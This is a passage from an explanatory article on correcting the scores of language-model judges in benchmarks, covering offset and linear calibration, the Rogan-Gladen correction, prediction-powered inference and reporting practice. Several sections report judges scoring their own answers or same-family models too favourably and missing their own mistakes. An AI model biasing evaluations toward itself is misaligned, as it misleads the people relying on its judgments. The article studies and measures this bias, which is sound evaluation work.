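The makers of the invented benchmark have used the experts' 40 scores to test the judge, and they can also use those scores to correct the judge's scores. A correction can remove an error the judge makes on all answers, but it works badly if there are too few expert scores to estimate the error or if the error differs between candidates.

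### Shifting and stretching the scores

Mean-offset calibration subtracts the average gap between the judge and the experts:

corrected score = judge's score − (judge's average − experts' average)

On the 40 answers in the expert sample, the judge averages 7.2 and the experts 6.9, so the correction lowers every judge score by 0.3 points. B's average falls from 7.7 to 7.4, but the order of the candidates stays the same.

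How much this helps depends on the size of the offset relative to the judge's other errors. The root mean square error, which counts large errors more heavily than the mean absolute error does, has two parts:

error² = offset² + (standard deviation of the gaps)²

In the invented benchmark, the differences between the judge's and the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. Removing the offset therefore lowers the error only from 1.53 to 1.50 points.

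The offsets in the essay audit by Sunkavalli were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest judge, scored essays 189 points too low on a scale of 1,000, and its error was 243 points. Removing the offset would reduce that error to √(243² − 189²), or 153 points. Llama 3.3 70B had an offset of only 30 points, so the same correction would only reduce its error from 183 to 181 points, and Claude would become the more accurate of the two.

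Sunkavalli also tested corrections on essays that had played no part in fitting them. The table gives the average error of the judges.

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Error, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays gave an improvement of 24 points, compared with 31 points from 100 essays. Shifting the whole scale cannot remove the remaining 160 points, which come from disagreement about individual essays, including noise in the human marks.

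Linear calibration changes the spread of the scores as well as their average:

corrected score = experts' average + b × (judge's score − judge's average)

Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 and the judge's 1.9. Setting b to 1.6/1.9, or 0.84, gives the corrected scores the same spread as the experts'. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.65 gives 0.55, the value of b that minimises the squared error on single answers. A judge's score of 10 becomes 9.3 with the larger b and 8.4 with the smaller one.

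The smaller b makes sense for single answers, because a very high score is probably partly luck. It is a poor choice for the candidates' averages, because most of that luck cancels out over 200 answers and the correction would cut real gaps between candidates almost in half.

In Sunkavalli's test, linear calibration did better than a simple offset, but the difference was too small to be reliable. Equipercentile calibration, which replaces each judge's score with the human score at the same percentile, did worse than both, because it also fitted chance patterns in the 100 essays.

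A fixed offset can't correct an error that varies with answer quality. Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Random error in the human marks exaggerates this pattern. To avoid this with the English essays, Sunkavalli grouped them by one person's marks and measured the judges' errors against another's. The pattern clearly remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

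Corrected scores can still be too inaccurate for decisions about individuals. Correcting Nova Lite's scores with an offset calculated from 100 essays cut the share of Portuguese essays it wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

### Correcting a pass rate

Some judges pass or fail answers instead of scoring them. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge passes some good answers correctly and some bad ones by mistake, so

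observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

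Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 60% of a candidate's answers. The true pass rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60, or 0.50. This can be checked with 100 answers. If 50 are good and 50 are bad, the judge passes 45 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, which makes 60 out of 100.

The denominator, 0.60 here, is called Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. It is also the factor by which the judge shrinks differences between candidates, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as a gap of 6.

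### When expert labels alone are better

The makers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the expert sample, which adds uncertainty. If p is the observed rate over n answers and T the corrected rate, the variance of T is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − T)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + T² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁]/(sens + spec − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the expert sample. With 200 judged answers and an expert sample of 20 good and 20 bad ones, the 95% interval for the example runs from 0.27 to 0.73. The experts' 40 verdicts alone would give a narrower interval, about 0.35 to 0.65, so the makers would do better to ignore the judge.

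Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If the true rate is 0.50 and the judge can score unlimited answers, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be at least about 0.85. If both are 0.90, the corrected judge is more precise for any true rate between 0.17 and 0.83.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues compared with users' votes on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to meet the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 mini met it.

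Precise corrections also require many labels. Lee and colleagues mention about 200 for an interval less than 0.1 wide, but the observed rate of 0.30 in their example corrects to zero, and the interval is narrower because it can't extend below zero. At a true rate of 0.50, correcting the same judge's scores that precisely would take about 640 labels, even with unlimited judged answers.

The method also works with more than two grades, using a table of how often the judge gives each grade to answers with a given correct grade. A scale from 0 to 10 would need 121 cells, far too many to estimate from 40 answers.

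### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects an average without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

corrected average = judge's average on the other answers − average of (judge's score − experts' score) on the expert sample

This is a mean offset with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the offset. It also works for verdicts if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the example, the judge passes 60% of the expert sample and the experts pass 50%, so the corrected rate is again 0.60 − 0.10, or 0.50.

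A refined version, PPI++, starts from the experts' scores and uses the judge only as far as it helps:

corrected average = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the expert sample)

The weight λ is close to zero for a poor judge, so the result depends almost entirely on the experts' scores. The table compares the methods in the example, where only the judge scored 200 answers and both the judge and the experts scored another 40.

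| Method | Estimated pass rate | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Correction from error rates | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Experts alone | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| PPI | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| PPI++ | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than the correction based on error rates when the expert sample is drawn at random from the same set of answers.

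PPI++ can also correct scores from 0 to 10. It can make the estimate as precise as one from 1/(1 − r²) times as many expert scores, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'. The makers' 40 expert scores could then give the same precision as about 69 scores at r = 0.65, or about 210 at r = 0.90.

PPI can fail if the expert sample isn't random. Suppose 75% of the answers in the sample are good, compared with 50% in the benchmark. The judge in the example would also pass 75% of the sample, because it would wrongly pass as many answers as it wrongly failed. The PPI correction would then be zero, leaving the estimate at 0.60. The correction from error rates would still give 0.50, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in the sample and the benchmark. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction from error rates mainly for this reason.

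### Estimating many judges' errors at once

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) corrected the scores of 14 judges together. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school pupils, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At these rates, Youden's index is only about 0.2, so a true gap of 10 points between two models would appear as about 2 points.

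Jain and colleagues fitted a regression to the 196 acceptance rates, one for each combination of judge and model. The regression estimates each model's share of valid feedback and each judge's sensitivity and specificity, using human labels for some of the models to anchor the results. The largest error was 15.8 percentage points without labels and 1.2 points with labels for five models. The best voting rule, which rejected feedback if at least four judges objected, had a largest error of 2.8 points.

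The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Only six models had human labels, so using five left one for each test, and the 1.2-point figure averages one error per test. Without any judge, guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points. Labelling the five additional models also took about 200 hours.

### New candidates and the judge's own answers

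The regression assumes that a judge makes the same errors on every model's answers. If the errors differ between models, a correction fitted on some models can make a comparison with another model less accurate.

Suppose models A and B both have a true pass rate of 0.50, and A is also the judge. Its sensitivity is 0.90 for both sets of answers, but its specificity is 0.70 for B's and only 0.50 for A's, because it misses more of its own mistakes. It therefore passes 60% of B's answers and 70% of A's. Correcting both scores with the error rates from B's answers gives the right figure for B, 0.50, but gives (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 0.67, for A, so the correction increases A's false lead from 10 points to 17.

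*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that correcting scores with error rates measured on other candidates removes the shrinkage of real gaps, but divides any error specific to the new candidate by Youden's index. The index is smaller for a less accurate judge, so the correction magnifies that judge's favouritism more.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe error on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the same correction put Gemma 3 12B behind by 21.8 points. The intervals for all these differences excluded zero, so Qwen would have appeared significantly more accurate.

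Both judges were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, Youden's index was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler therefore recommends comparing the index across candidates before applying the same correction to all of them. However, a shared correction can be wrong even when this check finds no clear difference. This happened on mathematics questions, where the models were almost equally accurate but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 to 8.9 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model came close to the truth in mathematics. In biology, it put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

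New versions of the same candidate cause similar problems. Li compared 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 software problems, using tests to check which fixes worked. Correcting the new agent's pass rate with the judge's error rates on the old agent raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of this increase probably comes from dividing by very small indexes, because in about a quarter of the resamples at least one index fell to zero or below.

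Li also found that judges accepted broken fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, even on the same problems, probably because a strong agent's mistakes look more like working code. Correcting a new, stronger agent's score with error rates measured on older, weaker ones would then make it look better than it is.

The opposite can happen when the judge can't answer the question correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own family, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same ones. They underrated models more accurate than themselves. The paper recommends calibrating each combination of judge and model separately.

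Correcting each candidate's scores separately requires enough expert scores for every candidate. The judge scored A's eight answers in the expert sample 0.7 points higher than the experts did, and the other 32 answers 0.2 points higher. Subtracting these offsets would lower A's average to 7.2 and B's to 7.5. But the 95% interval for A's offset runs from −0.3 to 1.7, so A's corrected average could be from 6.2 to 8.2. Reducing the standard error of each offset to 0.2 would require about 56 expert-scored answers per candidate.

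The makers therefore publish the offsets but leave the ranking uncorrected. If they change the judge or the rubric, they will need to estimate the offsets again. In Sunkavalli's audit, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by more than three quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks.

### What papers report

Anand checked how much detail published papers give about their judges. Five searches found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. Anand randomly sampled 320 of them, and 227 of those contained a comparison based on a model judge. A language model then looked for specific details in each paper and had to quote the evidence.

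Fewer than one in four papers said whether the evaluation had been run more than once. The share was 19.8% based on the model's answers and 16.7% in 30 papers that a person checked without seeing those answers. Some authors may have repeated the evaluation without saying so, but readers can't tell. Most papers named the judge (91.2%) and gave the number of questions (70.0%), but only 45.8% reported any measure of uncertainty.

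Many reported improvements are also small. The smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect on MT-Bench's 80 questions was 0.54 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand could compare 17 reported MT-Bench improvements with this threshold, and all were smaller, with a median of 0.17 points.

In *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Lagonsin (2026) describes Google's advice to repeat runs, correct agreement with experts for chance and use at least two judge models. Fiedler adds that authors should say whether and how they corrected the scores, and whether they applied the same correction to all candidates.

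### A complete validation statement

A typical paper might describe the invented benchmark in one line: "Using a frontier model as judge, we find that Model A performs best, with an average score of 7.9." Readers couldn't tell from this that Model A was the judge, or that two other judges preferred Model B. A complete statement would be:

> Model A (version of 1 October 2026), which is also one of the five candidates, A to E, scored all 1,000 answers once, from 0 to 10, between 9 and 11 November 2026. We publish the exact prompt, settings, rubric, reference answers, candidate answers and scores. The judge scored 100 of the answers five times with caching turned off, and its scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Two experts with no stake in any candidate independently scored 40 answers, eight from each candidate, to 20 randomly chosen questions. They used the judge's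 rubric and saw neither the candidates' names nor the judge's scores. The two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.47, which gives their average a reliability of 0.64. The judge's correlation with that average was 0.65 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.83, allowing for two answers per question), and its mean absolute error was 1.2 points. The judge and the experts preferred the same answer in 15 of 20 pairs. The judge scored 0.2 points higher than the experts on answers from B to E (−0.3 to 0.7) and 0.7 points higher on its own answers (−0.3 to 1.7). We did not correct the published scores. The main judge gave A to E average scores of 7.9, 7.7, 7.4, 6.8 and 6.1. Two judges from other developers, whose exact versions we list with the scores, gave them 7.0, 7.1, 6.7, 6.1 and 5.3 (Judge 2) and 8.3, 8.4, 8.2, 7.9 and 7.5 (Judge 3). Compared with these two judges, the main judge scored its own answers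 about 0.4 points too high. We found the same excess on 25 questions that A and at least one other candidate had answered incorrectly. The expert sample gives an estimate of 0.5 points, but its interval is wide (−0.7 to 1.7). All three judges place C, D and E third, fourth and fifth. We do not claim that either A or B is better than the other.
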